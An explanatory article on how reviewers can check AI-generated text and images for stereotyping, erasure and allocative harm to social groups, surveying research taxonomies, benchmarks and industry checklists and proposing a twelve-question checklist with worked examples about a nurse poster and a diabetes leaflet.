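# Checklists for reviewing AI-generated text and images for harm to social groups

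## What counts as harming or misrepresenting a group?

A checklist for reviewing AI-generated content is a fixed list of questions that a human reviewer answers about a text or image before anyone uses it. Schools, employers, charities and publishers now use material from generative AI models, which are programs that produce text or pictures from a written request (the prompt). Much of this material depicts people as members of a group, such as women, Muslims, pensioners or wheelchair users. The reviewer checks whether the material stereotypes or demeans a group, leaves it out, or is likely to leave its members worse off.

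Suppose an employer asks a model for a paragraph about age for the staff handbook, with a picture. The model returns this:

> Older workers are loyal and patient. They can find new software difficult, so a younger colleague should show them how to use it.

The picture shows a grey-haired man frowning at a laptop while a young woman points at the screen. One reviewer might approve the piece because its tone is kind, its advice is practical, and some older workers would welcome the help. Another might reject it because it describes everyone past a certain age as the same sort of person, and a manager who has read it may hesitate to put a 58-year-old on the database course.

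Those two objections have separate names. Representational harm occurs when a text or image stereotypes a group's members, demeans them or leaves them out. Allocative harm occurs when a group receives fewer resources, opportunities or services, such as places on the course. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and others popularized the terms in 2017, and Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) used them in *Language (Technology) is Power* to sort 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty of the papers gave allocative harm as a reason for the work, but only four had a technique for measuring or reducing it. Many papers on stereotypes justified the work by citing later effects they had not measured, such as effects on the sorting of CVs. *Language (Technology) is Power* advises treating a bad portrayal as a harm in its own right, because language helps to keep some groups above others. On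 that view, a reviewer can object to the handbook paragraph before anybody has lost a place on the course.

A system can also harm a group by working less well for its members. If the employer's voice assistant kept mishearing older staff, it would harm them regardless of what it wrote about them. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) lists the effects on such users as annoyance at a system that fails to acknowledge who they are, extra effort to make it work, and loss of its benefits. Researchers classify this harm differently. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and made it a separate category alongside representational and allocative harm. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, treat it as something that can both lower a group's standing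 and restrict its access to resources. A reviewer cannot detect this harm from a single paragraph of output, because that requires comparing how well the system works for different people.

### What an output does, and what follows from it

The literature often conflates stereotyping, which is something an output does, with harm, which is something that happens to people. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research set out to separate the two, drawing on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who studied how people do things by saying things. Austin distinguished the words of a sentence such as "Can you pass the salt?" from the act they perform, here a request, and from whatever happens as a result, such as someone passing the salt or passing the pepper by mistake. He called the act "illocutionary" and its consequences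 "perlocutionary effects".

Many theorists define the act by what the speaker intends. Corvi and colleagues hold that a model has no intentions, so they classify the act by how a human reader would understand the words under ordinary conventions. On this account, the handbook paragraph performs the same act whether or not anyone meant harm.

On one account, an output causes representational harm when it entrenches a harmful social hierarchy. A social hierarchy gives some people or groups more power, status, resources or opportunity than others. The hierarchies that matter for fairness are based on things that shape nearly everyone's identity, such as race, gender, age, religion, disability and class, so an insult to a rival team's fans would not count.

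First-order effects occur as the system generates the output, and second-order effects occur afterwards. Corvi and colleagues count entrenchment as first-order because generating the output is enough to reproduce the hierarchy. Changes in people's beliefs and feelings can be of either order. The handbook paragraph repeats a familiar ranking of young over old as soon as it is generated, and the 61-year-old employee who requested it may feel hurt on reading it. The manager's decision about the database course, weeks later, is a second-order effect. Corvi and colleagues call this kind of decision the "enactment" of a hierarchy, and they define allocative harm as such enactment.

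If reproducing a hierarchy is enough to entrench it, then every stereotyping output does harm as soon as it appears, and no study could show otherwise. Studies can, however, test whether an output changes what readers believe and whether they act on it. Corvi and colleagues think researchers could measure one proposed harm, reduced participation in public life, only by studying behaviour over time. A reviewer can therefore judge from an output whether it stereotypes a group, but has to estimate its effect on people.

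On this account, text must mention a hierarchy to entrench it, but mentioning it is not enough. The text must also assert that the ranking is right, give a reason for it, encourage people to act on it, or redraw it, for instance by denying that some group exists. Corvi and colleagues give the example of a statement that gay people may experience discrimination at work, which brings a hierarchy to mind without strengthening it. A handbook that reported age discrimination in training would pass for the same reason.

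They then define three kinds of act by how each handles similarity and difference.

**Stereotyping** presents members of a group as sharing a characteristic that sets them apart from outsiders, and treats that characteristic as a mark of a genuine member. A mild example is "Older people prefer a phone call to an email." It implies that younger people do not, and that a 70-year-old woman who prefers email is not a true member of her age group.

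**Demeaning** language lowers a group's standing by setting it apart from others, without claiming that real members must have some characteristic. "Keep an eye on the older staff at the summer party" is a mild example. It recommends treating older people like children but makes no claim about what they are like, so a reviewer who looks only for false statements would miss it.

**Erasure** misrepresents groups only by overstating their similarity. The output makes the range of groups look simpler than it is or treats different groups as one. For example, "Deaf and hard-of-hearing staff need the same support" ignores the difference between people who sign and people who want a hearing loop. Corvi and colleagues note that erasure is especially hard to identify because the evidence is often something missing. Engelmann and Susser add a variant in which a group appears, but with the symbols and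 customs of a more dominant one.

Corvi and colleagues divide the three acts into 36 finer patterns, which do not always fit neatly under one act. They class admiring talk of a group's bravery in adversity as demeaning, yet a footnote counts the very similar "inspiration porn" as stereotyping. They read a joke comparing women to Ferraris as both demeaning and stereotyping. The distinction depends on whether a characteristic is treated as a mark of authentic membership in the group. That is hard to judge for a reviewer with many captions to check, so a checklist can allow both answers.

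Statements about one person raise a different difficulty. "Sally is terrible at math" matches a stereotype about women, but Corvi and colleagues decline to call it a harm to a group, because nobody has established that Sally is a woman, or even human, and the sentence may be a fair report of her marks. The handbook picture also shows only one man, but he appears under a heading about older workers, so a reader will take him to represent them. He would not represent a group on a page about laptops, unless every such page showed a man like him, which a reviewer could not know from a single page. Corvi and colleagues wrote their definitions for language. They expect the approach to extend to pictures but leave the adaptation to others.

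### Praise, neutrality and truth

"Loyal and patient" is a compliment, but it is still a stereotype under this definition, which depends on sameness and difference, not tone. Corvi and colleagues cite benevolent sexism, which praises women in ways that keep them subordinate, and the "model minority" myth, which portrays one ethnic group as uniformly hard-working and successful. The handbook's compliment could have a similar effect if a manager who thinks of older staff as patient gives them the repetitive jobs.

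Psychologists generally take the broad view as well. *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (2024) follows them in defining a stereotype as a characteristic, whether positive, neutral or negative, that people associate with a social category. Work on AI often uses a narrower definition. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, restricts the term to "negative and immutable abstractions" about a group. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which introduces bias tests in Spanish and Catalan, acknowledges that stereotypes need not be negative but covers only negative ones.

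The choice of definition determines how a reviewer treats the handbook's first sentence. The broad definition seems the better starting point, since a reviewer who looks for hostile wording will miss most of the problems in politely worded text. But it cannot be the only test. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected some 650,000 short stories from 23 language models and identified traits that the models gave to particular groups unusually often. They then asked 247 people in Britain whether each pairing reinforced a harmful stereotype. By a deliberately strict standard, 15% did. A reviewer who rejected every generalisation would therefore reject many harmless ones, such as pensioners being retired or farmers living in rural areas.

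Engelmann and Susser argue that we should judge portrayals by "parity of participation" rather than by whether they are false. Under this standard, which they borrow from the political theorist Nancy Fraser, social arrangements should let people deal with one another as peers. Inaccuracy is a useful warning, but an inaccurate portrayal becomes an injustice when it helps to lower a group's standing. A wrong date for a religious festival misrepresents the people who keep it but probably doesn't lower their standing, while some accurate portrayals may help to keep a group's standing low. A checklist therefore needs separate questions about misrepresentation and harm.

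### Why models produce such content

Much of this harm comes from the training data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes how it can arise from openly hostile text, subtler slants in wording and framing, and a shortage of material from some cultures. The filters that developers use to select "quality" text can add to the problem by removing what members of a group write about themselves while keeping what outsiders write about them. Later training can then reduce the remaining variety. The rest of the harm comes from gaps in the prompt. If someone asks for a picture of a furniture mover without specifying sex, age or race, the model has to supply all three. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried 4,705 scenes and found that about a third leaned towards a known stereotype when the prompt left the relevant detail unspecified.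 On the 1,831 scenes they kept because of such a lean, the image model Qwen-Image produced the stereotype in 52% of pictures and its opposite in 5%.

Specifying gender in a prompt does not always work. Qwen-Image produced a man every time Dai and colleagues requested "a woman mover". When the prompt leaves gender open, models do not always follow the expected stereotype. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models for an American chief executive, 30 times each, and got a woman in 77% to 100% of cases, although the real share is 33%. Some of these choices are made before image generation starts, because many image systems first have a language model expand the prompt under hidden instructions from the developer. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) found that removing those instructions weakened the link between neutral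 job titles and one sex.

### Checklists, rubrics and benchmarks

A checklist helps a reviewer decide whether to use, change or drop a particular output. It best suits people who are responsible for the final material, such as an editor, a teacher or whoever approves the staff handbook. They can consider things that no general test includes, such as who will see the output and what it is for. But a yes from one reviewer may not mean the same thing as a yes from another.

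A rubric is a checklist with defined answers, categories or scores, which make it possible to compare reviewers. Researchers use rubrics when they collect many judgements. For FairPrism, a dataset of 5,000 English prompts and AI responses, people rated how far each response stereotyped or demeaned groups defined by gender or sexuality. The guidelines reserved "very" for remarks about a whole group and "somewhat" for remarks about an individual who might belong to one. Corvi and colleagues object that asking about degree encourages raters to apply their own standards. They propose asking raters which pattern is present, which hierarchy it involves and which group it targets. They expect this to improve agreement but leave testing it to later work.

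To turn their definitions into a rubric, the designer decides who will fill it in (paid crowdworkers, people with experience of the matter, or an AI model), how detailed the answers should be, and which groups and acts to cover. The designer then defines every term, with examples, counterexamples and borderline cases, and tests the rubric. After testing, the designer will probably have to go through these steps again.

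A checklist is used to review a particular text or image, while an automated benchmark tests the model that produced it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines benchmarks as standardised datasets, tasks and metrics that allow comparison across models and over time. BBQ, a well-known benchmark, consists of questions about people, some of which can't be answered from the accompanying text, and the score reflects whether the model falls back on a stereotype. A Claude Opus model scores 99.7% on it. Yet in the stories that Le Jeune and colleagues collected, all 23 models, including recent Claude and GPT models, produced at least 20 pairings that their raters judged harmful. A near-perfect benchmark score is therefore a poor reason to approve the handbook paragraph.

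Developers run benchmarks when they release a model, and outside researchers run them afterwards. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources. They found that developers' reporting on bias was sparse and declining, while outside researchers covered it more broadly and rigorously. An employer choosing a model for its handbook will often learn more from the outside research, but will still have to read what the model writes.

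## What do the checklists in use ask?

Advertisers, newsrooms, aid organisations and city planners have written lists of questions for reviewing AI-generated content, but the lists have little in common. Many of the questions are for people who buy the software or write the prompts, and fewer would help someone review the finished text.

### Before there is anything to review

Company policy is the starting point furthest from the content under review. In *New framework seeks to help brands leverage AI inclusively* (2025), the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) reported that 90% of multinationals thought it very or extremely important to address bias when using generative AI in marketing, but only 27% said their companies were doing anything about it. The WFA's framework has five headings: principles, policies, processes, people and partners. These concern how a company organises itself.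 A company could have sensible measures under all five and still publish the picture of the frowning man with the laptop if nobody had told the person approving it what to look for.

*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* is more detailed and is mainly for people who build models. It has a documentation checklist for each of six stages: formulating the problem, assembling data, designing the model, training it, evaluating it, and monitoring its use. At the first stage, the team writes down what the model is for, which uses would be harmful, and whether automation has made unfairness worse in that field before. At the evaluation stage, the team lists the outputs that would be a problem in this setting and explains what it has chosen not to test. After release, team members record who is watching the model and how they will respond to unsafe content.

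All of these answers are written explanations, and the Playbook deliberately does not say which ones are right, because people with different values may reasonably disagree. The answers give a team a good record of its thinking but are little help to an editor with ten minutes. Like Microsoft's 2020 fairness checklist, the Playbook suits people who can change the system. The *Financial Times* also uses internal checklists for AI products, according to Sharma's Reuters Institute article *It's a feature, not a bug*. They cover questions including whether the training data are representative and whether staff can disable the model if something goes wrong.

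African Women in Media's *Guidelines for the Ethical and Responsible Use of AI* (2026), which grew out of focus groups and surveys with women journalists across the continent, include tests for newsrooms to run before buying an AI tool. A small newsroom can't retrain a model, so it needs to find problems while it can still decide not to buy. Staff ask the tool for a picture of an African family having dinner at home and check whether the bodies, hairstyles and house look varied and real. They ask for a paragraph about a successful entrepreneur in Senegal and check whether it is about a man in a predictable line of business. They also have a synthetic newsreader introduce herself as Ngozi Mbithe and check how the name is pronounced. These tests cost almost nothing and use the newsroom's own subjects. But one paragraph about a male entrepreneur could be chance, so the newsroom ought to run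 each prompt many times.

The most recent of the advertising guides, *The 3Cs Playbook* (2026), starts with how risky the task is. It comes from the Unstereotype Alliance, an industry group that UN Women convened in 2017. Its grid rates each use of AI on two axes. Identity representation is how far the AI helps to portray people, cultures, roles or lived experience, and external visibility is how much of the AI's part people outside the company will see. Writing the first draft of a campaign brief counts as lower risk because it scores low on both, while inventing human characters for an advert scores high on both and counts as higher risk.

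The grid measures risk to the brand's reputation, which is not quite the same as risk to the people portrayed. For example, a marketing team might build profiles of its customers from synthetic data that the public will never see, but these profiles may determine which customers the campaign tries to reach. The Alliance also lists writing alt text, the picture description that a blind reader's software reads aloud, alongside inventing fantasy creatures. But alt text for a photograph of a person has to describe that person, and elsewhere the same guide recommends checking it with people who share the identities shown. A reviewer who borrows the grid should probably give the identity axis more weight.

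"Curate" and "Craft", the guide's checklists for choosing data and writing prompts, contain one question that every reviewer could use, which is what the prompt left unsaid and whether the user is comfortable with the model making its own assumptions there. Dai and colleagues found that many stereotypes enter the output through those gaps. The guide also prints two grids of nurse headshots, made from the same prompt by successive versions of Google's image model, and credits the newer version's improvement to more inclusive training data. The two grids can't establish that, because the hidden instructions that many systems add to a prompt could have changed too.

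### What reviewers ask about a finished text or picture

The "Control" checklist in the Unstereotype Alliance's guide is a workable five-step routine for reviewing generated material, although the Alliance says the guide is not for generating images or content directly, since that carries risks that need separate thought. For *process*, the team sets fixed points at which someone always reviews the output, such as after generation and before final selection. For *criteria*, it applies the same standards throughout, including representation, realism and fairness. For *comparison*, it looks at outputs singly, in batches and side by side, because a single picture can't reveal repetition. For *correction*, it agrees how people will flag, challenge and fix a biased output. For *feedback*, it uses what the reviewers learned to revise the prompts and shares it with colleagues and the AI vendor.

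The specific questions come from an older framework of presence, perspective and personality, which gives a reviewer more guidance than a word like "fairness". The Unstereotype Alliance (2021) has published a summary of the framework but keeps the full version for members. Under presence, the reviewer asks who appears, who the central character is, and whether the cast reflects the mix of people in that market. Under perspective, the reviewer asks who drives the story and whether it treats anyone as an object. Under personality, the reviewer asks whether the characters are rounded and in control of their lives.

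The handbook picture shows an older man and a younger woman, so it passes a quick check for presence, and a reviewer who only counted faces would have approved it. It does worse on perspective, because she acts and he receives help, and worst on personality, because the viewer learns only that he is confused.

A shorter version from the Unstereotype Alliance (2025) adds "Who isn't included, and why?" This may be the most useful question in the set, because erasure is easy to miss. Other questions work poorly outside advertising. One is whether the creative team is diverse, which nobody can tell from the output. Another is whether characters seem empowered. A reviewer who applied that question literally would reject a truthful picture of a patient in pain.

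Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, offers something narrower and easier to apply. Working with community organisations in Montréal, Mushkani studied AI-generated pictures of streets and squares of the kind that planners show to residents. Reviewers look for six faults:

- Demographic skew: some apparent group is systematically missing or over-represented across a whole class of prompts.
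- Tokenistic inclusion: a single "representative" person serves as a prop for diversity in a scene that otherwise ignores them.
- Stereotyped roles: disabled people, for example, appear only when someone is helping them.
- Enforcement as a proxy for safety: the picture conveys safety mainly through police, guards or weapons.
- Escalating surveillance: cameras or monitoring towers dominate the scene without any stated reason.
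- Context failure: the place isn't plausibly a public space, or contains unrelated hazards.

The code for policing shows why a reviewer needs to know the setting. Suppose a planner asks for a picture of a safe town square and the model adds two police officers. The officers will reassure some residents and alarm others, depending on how the police have treated people like them. A reviewer who uses the Alliance's questions or looks for stereotypes might miss this, because the picture may not show anyone from the affected group. Mushkani tells reviewers to judge from visible cues, apply the codes conservatively, and send ambiguous cases to a group for discussion.

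*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tests AI tools for writing interactive stories, in which the audience's choices affect the plot. It scores narratives from 1 to 5 on three scales, whereas Mushkani's reviewers assign codes. Fairness is how evenly a narrative distributes agency, accountability and legitimacy among groups. Representation is how accurately, fully and variously it portrays them, and sensitivity is how carefully it handles trauma and vulnerability. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, assigns the scores.

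The prompts, written to provoke bias, ask models for the main events of a given decade in a given country for a given sort of person. One answer, about heterosexual men in 1980s Sweden, scored 3 on all three scales. An editor can learn almost nothing from those scores, but could act straight away on the explanation beneath them: women appear mainly as part of the setting, and the passage on AIDS treats the epidemic as the end of heterosexual "free love" and passes over the gay men who suffered most.

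Koenitz and colleagues also point out that a higher score does not necessarily mean a better story, since an author may want a stereotype to subvert it. They had one person with experience of each country and identity review the results, and they call the exercise exploratory.

News organisations add questions about where the material came from. The "Human Touch" checklist from African Women in Media requires at least one quotation or observation that a person gathered. The editor must also consider whether the central angle is specific to this community or could apply to any other region. This unusual question is useful because it catches generic copy that is inoffensive but doesn't describe the community. The checklist also asks whether someone has checked the output for cultural, racial and gender stereotypes and corrected them, but an editor who looked and missed them all could honestly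 tick that box.

A second form, for use just before publication, has fields for the reviewing editor's name and the date, and a yes-or-no box for whether the piece needs a cultural sensitivity review. It gives no criteria for answering yes and does not specify who would do the review.

Longer checklists take more time to discuss. Sharma attended a workshop at the Alan Turing Institute where researchers presented 33 kinds of bias, with prompts for discussing them. The discussion was lively and long, and she doubted that a hard-pressed newsroom could manage it.

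Aid organisations often first consider whether to make an image at all. Fairpicture's *The Fair Imagery Manifesto* commits its supporters to checking prompts and outputs for bias, labelling AI images, and using them only for conceptual or clearly illustrative purposes. Plan International, a children's charity, adopted guidance against using AI to depict individual children, according to e-mc2.gr's *AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images being used by aid agencies*. The charity had used AI images in a 2023 campaign to protect the privacy of real girls.

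Inventing a face protects the privacy of the person who would have been photographed, which is a serious reason to do it. But it protects only that person. A synthetic picture can still shape how people see a community, as Mensen met een Missie's *The ethics of using AI imagery* (2025) points out. Fairpicture's *Poverty Porn in the era of generative AI* makes the same objection to invented scenes of suffering. Aid photography has long relied on consent forms, but they can't deal with this problem because there is no real person to give consent.

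### What happens after a flag

The Unstereotype Alliance leaves each team to decide how to correct the faults it finds, and suggests a "kill switch" for outputs that cross an agreed boundary. It also gives an example of outside advice, in which the developers of an AI tool that put people into Cadbury's old posters consulted an LGBTQ+ charity and members of the parent company's diversity network.

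Mushkani attaches an action to each code. Staff filter out a picture with an implausible setting. If a picture shows stereotyped roles, they withdraw it and revise the prompt. Skew leads to an audit of the whole class of images, and enforcement cues can lead a city to suspend a class of prompts. When people can't agree, they log the competing positions, the evidence, what remains unresolved, and who must do what by when. If the city suspends a system, a memo lists what must happen before anyone switches it back on.

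African Women in Media wants newsrooms to log corrections to AI drafts because women journalists do much of this work and nobody counts the hours. Each entry names the tool, the correction, the time it took and the type of fault, such as cultural bias, gender stereotype or fabricated information. If one tool consistently needs 50% more correction than another, the newsroom has grounds for dropping it.

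| Instrument | Groups named | Unit reviewed | Form of answer | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstereotype Alliance | Long list, including gender, race, age, disability, class, religion and body size | Marketing material, singly and in batches | Open questions against shared criteria | Team's own correction method; lessons go into prompts and to the vendor |
| Mushkani | Apparent demographics, especially disability, race and gender expression | One image, or all images from a class of prompts | Six codes; unclear cases stay open | Set action for each code, from filtering to suspension |
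| Koenitz and colleagues | No closed list; tests vary country, gender and sexuality | Generated story or historical outline | Three scores from 1 to 5, with an explanation | Author decides |
| *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* | Social groups in general, with examples | Dataset or model, at six stages | Written documentation | Team plans a response from suggested remedies |
| African Women in Media | Culture, race and gender | Tool before purchase; article before publication | Mostly yes or no, with name and date | Journalist corrects and logs the fault |
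| Fairpicture | Race, gender, age, disability, class, religion, geography and any other identity | Prompt and image | Public commitment | Correct the bias |

The second column matters because an editor who checked only for culture, race and gender would have no reason to question the handbook's remark about older workers. A longer list helps, but no list is complete, so the reviewer should add any other groups the piece concerns.

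### Twelve questions in working order

None of these instruments covers every step of reviewing a single output, from identifying its purpose to recording the decision, but together they provide enough material for a checklist that does. Some of the wording below is adapted because several of the originals concern whole models or advertising campaigns.

| Step | Question | Adapted from |
|---|---|---|
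| Purpose and audience | 1. What is this for, who will see it, and how much does it portray people's identities? | *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, intended use; Unstereotype Alliance, risk grid |
| | 2. What did the prompt leave open, and are we content with what the model supplied? | Unstereotype Alliance, "Craft" |
| Who is shown | 3. Who appears or is mentioned, and who is at the centre? | Unstereotype Alliance, presence |
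| | 4. Does the balance of people suit the purpose? | Mushkani, demographic skew |
| How they are shown | 5. Is anyone in a stereotyped role, or there only as a token? | Mushkani, stereotyped roles and tokenistic inclusion |
| | 6. Who acts and decides, and who is only acted upon? | Koenitz and colleagues, fairness; Unstereotype Alliance, perspective |
| | 7. Has someone checked the facts and local details against a source other than the model? | African Women in Media, manual verification |
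| What is missing | 8. Who isn't included, and why? | Unstereotype Alliance, presence |
| Possible effects | 9. Could any detail frighten, shame or shut out some of the people who see it? | Mushkani, enforcement cues; Koenitz and colleagues, sensitivity |
| | 10. Could anyone who relies on it lose a service or an opportunity, or have to work harder to get it? | *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, allocative and quality-of-service harms |
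| Decision and record | 11. Do we use it, revise it, or refer it to someone who knows more? | Mushkani, deliberative review |
| | 12. Who decided, when, what changed, and what is still in dispute? | African Women in Media, sign-off and log; Mushkani, disagreement log |

Some of these questions call for a short description. For the others, "yes", "no" or "can't tell" is enough if the reviewer points to the words or part of the picture that supports the answer. Reviewers need to feel free to answer "can't tell". When Mushkani showed residents pairs of generated street scenes and let them choose neither, they chose neither in 1,100 of 2,100 comparisons. They were more likely to do so when the two images looked alike, the prompt was vague, or the question depended on something the picture couldn't show. Without that option, they would have had to state a preference in many cases where they were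 unsure.

The order also saves work, because the reviewer can probably stop after the first question if a draft is for internal use and doesn't mention people. Nobody has tested these twelve questions as a set, so a team that uses them should expect to drop or reword some.

### A grid of nurse portraits

In a hypothetical example, a clinic is making a poster headed "Could you be a nurse?" for a school careers fair. It asks an image model for nine professional headshots of nurses. The model returns eight women in blue scrubs and one man in a white coat with a stethoscope round his neck. Skin tones vary, and everyone looks under 35.

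The first question calls for care here because the poster is public, is aimed at teenagers and shows only people. The prompt didn't specify sex, age or clothing, and the model supplied all three.

The balance of men and women is harder to judge. Nursing is a mostly female occupation in many countries, so eight women out of nine may be close to accurate. But the poster is meant to make pupils of either sex think that the job might suit them, and one man is too few for that. The same reviewer might reasonably accept the ratio on a slide about hand-washing for existing staff.

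The white coat would be wrong on either nurse. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* uses pictures of female nurses and male doctors as an example of stereotyping, and the model has reproduced that pattern in a picture that was supposed to contain only nurses. The picture also fails the seventh question because of the coat, since a photograph of the clinic's staff would show all its nurses in blue.

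Under "what is missing", the reviewer notes that nobody is middle-aged or older. Religion and most disabilities don't show in a headshot, so for those the reviewer answers "can't tell". Asking for a visible sign of every identity would be a mistake, because giving each of the nine faces one emblem would make each person a token.

The clinic could lose some possible applicants, though nobody can tell how many from the poster. The decision is to revise the picture. The new prompt specifies four men and five women, aged from their twenties to their sixties, all in the same blue uniform. The reviewer then repeats the full review on the new picture, because image models don't always follow the prompt.

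Suppose the model produces what was requested this time. The second grid passes, with a line on the poster saying the faces are AI-generated, so that pupils don't expect to meet these nurses at the clinic. The Unstereotype Alliance also asks whether AI is right for the task at all. Photographs of the clinic's own nurses, taken with their permission, might have been simpler.

### A clinic leaflet

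The same clinic asks a language model for a short leaflet and gets this:

> Free diabetes checks, weekdays 9 to 5. People of South Asian descent have a higher risk of type 2 diabetes, so please don't wait for symptoms. If you need help with English, bring a relative to translate. If you fast for Ramadan, take your tablets after sunset instead.

The sentence about risk passes, though a nervous reviewer might strike it out for saying that an ethnic group differs from others. One of the clinic's doctors confirms the claim against national guidance, and the sentence is meant to bring people in for a check that could help them. It doesn't blame anyone's diet or suggest that patients from that group neglect their health.

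The sentence about translation sounds friendly but does badly on the tenth question. A patient may have no relative who speaks English, or may not want a teenage daughter to hear the results. Patients who need language help have to arrange it themselves before they can use a service that others can just walk into. The reviewer rings reception to check that the clinic provides free interpreters, then changes the line to "We can book you an interpreter free of charge". If the clinic didn't provide them, the fault would lie with its service, and no rewording could correct it. On the eighth question, the reviewer finds that the people who most need this sentence can't read it because the leaflet is in English, so the clinic orders translations.

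The last line has to go to someone else. Moving a tablet to the evening may be harmless for one medicine and dangerous for another, and the reviewer isn't qualified to say which. Nor does the reviewer know how patients who fast would take the advice, or whether it answers what they actually want to ask. The pharmacist can settle the medical point but can't speak for those patients. They, in turn, can explain how the line reads but can't vouch for the dose. So the reviewer consults both. Simply deleting the line would be quicker, but it would leave fasting patients without any advice. The log entry might read:

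> On 11 January, J. Price reviewed the line on fasting in draft 2 of the diabetes leaflet. Price couldn't tell whether the line is safe for every tablet (question 7) or how patients who fast will react to it (question 9). The line has gone to the pharmacist and three patients who fast, and their replies are due on 18 January. Printing is on hold until then.

If the patients disagree about the wording, the clinic still has to choose. It adds their objections and its reasons to the entry so that whoever revises the leaflet next year doesn't have to discover them again.

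## When is a group difference a stereotype, and when is it accurate?

The clinic's leaflet and the staff handbook each set a group apart. The leaflet tells people of South Asian descent that they have a higher risk of diabetes, and the handbook tells managers that older workers can find new software difficult. Both statements might rest on real averages, yet the leaflet's sentence should stand and the handbook's should not. The definition of stereotyping from Corvi and colleagues doesn't fully explain why, because it turns on how a text presents a group. Five more questions usually do:

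1. Is the claim true, of whom exactly, and at what rate?
2. Does membership of the group matter to the task?
3. Does the text apply an average to an individual?
4. Does it leave out a cause?
5. Would it treat another group the same way, and if not, is there a reason?

### How the questions work

"Older workers find new software difficult" could mean that all of them do, that most do, or that they do so more often than younger people. Evidence is likely to support only the last claim. Suppose a firm's records show that 30% of staff over 55 struggled with the last new system, compared with 20% of younger staff. The difference is real, but 70% of the older staff had no trouble. If the firm has 100 older employees and 300 younger ones, 30 older people and 60 younger people struggled. A course for older staff alone would miss two-thirds of the people who needed it. The reviewer should also check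 where and when a figure was collected, since an American rate may be wrong for a British clinic.

Whether a group difference is relevant depends on the task. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, separate "morally decisive" factors, which can justify treating people differently, from "morally arbitrary" ones, which can't. Their condition for fairness is F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d), where F is the distribution of some benefit or harm b, d is the set of decisive factors, and s and s′ are any two sets of arbitrary factors. People who are alike in the decisive factors should therefore have the same prospects, whatever group they belong to. For a place on the database course, the decisive factors are whether someone uses the database and how well they know it, and age is arbitrary. For an invitation to a diabetes check, ancestry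 is decisive because it changes the risk. The formula doesn't determine which factors are decisive, and Truong and colleagues leave that to discussion with people who know the field and people the system affects.

*FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models using questions based on three human biases: applying a group average to an individual (representativeness bias), blaming people's character for something their circumstances caused (attribution error), and favouring one's own group. The test has factual and judgement questions for each of 19 American statistics, such as unemployment, voter turnout and life expectancy. A factual question asks which sex or race has the highest rate. A judgement question describes four invented people by name, age, gender and race, and asks, for example, which of them a supermarket guard should think least likely to have shoplifted.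 Some versions state the relevant statistic first, to see whether it changes the answer. A good model gets the factual questions right and shows no preference between groups on the judgement questions.

Huang and colleagues also prove that accuracy and evenness trade off against each other. If there are k groups to choose from and a model answers a share a of the questions correctly, the evenness of its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, can't exceed

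−[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k.

With four groups and 70% of answers correct, the ceiling on the fairness score is about 0.68, and with every answer correct it is zero. This limit applies only when the same set of answers is judged on both accuracy and fairness. The proof doesn't rule out a model that is accurate on factual questions and even-handed on judgement questions.

A missing cause is harder to spot because the sentence may still be true. Suppose the firm's older staff do know the software less well because managers stopped sending them on courses. The handbook would then present a management failure as a trait of the staff, and probably encourage managers to keep denying them training. A short text can't explain everything, but a reviewer should look again at any sentence that leaves readers to guess why a group differs.

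Swapping the group is a quick way to find claims that need a reason. If "Older workers are loyal and patient" becomes "Younger workers are loyal and patient," it sounds odd, which suggests that the original wasn't based on evidence. But a swap that changes the verdict doesn't prove bias. A leaflet that correctly says one group has a higher than average risk would be wrong if it named a group whose risk was no higher than average.

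### Three cases

In an invented example, 12% of patients of South Asian descent have type 2 diabetes, compared with 6% of other patients. The leaflet's sentence still passes, but a referral letter with the line "Mr Rahman is South Asian, so he is probably diabetic" fails, because 88% of the group don't have the disease and a blood test will show whether he does. A draft that attributes the higher rate to "their diet" gives a cause that nobody has checked. If the national guidance names other groups at higher risk, the clinic needs a reason for leaving them out.

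Suppose a museum asks an image generator for a picture of the signing of the American Declaration of Independence. The signatories were all white men, so showing them as a racially mixed group or including women among them would be false. But an all-white crowd in a Philadelphia street scene from the same year would wrongly generalize from the signatories to the city, which had both free and enslaved Black residents. The caption for the signing could explain why no women or Black people were among the signatories. The museum could also ask the same tool for a picture of a Zulu regiment, and should look into the reason if the tool diversifies only the Americans.

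Stereotypes about occupations often enter a translation when the source text doesn't state a person's sex. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't reveal the doctor's sex, but English normally requires "he" or "she". If a hospital has a model translate a Turkish doctor's reference, the translation may use "he" throughout. Even if most doctors in Turkey were men, "he" would be a guess about this one, and sex has no bearing on whether someone is a good doctor. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, favour showing the user both versions, which makes the choice explicit. A report on how many women practise medicine, however, has to mention sex because that is its subject.

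### When equal treatment is the mistake

Wang and colleagues argue more broadly that research on fair AI has come to treat almost any difference between groups as unfair. One of their examples is a Gemini answer that recommended Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on the assumption that a fair model ignores group membership. Only three both required a model to recognise a difference between groups and made clear whether the question concerned facts or values.

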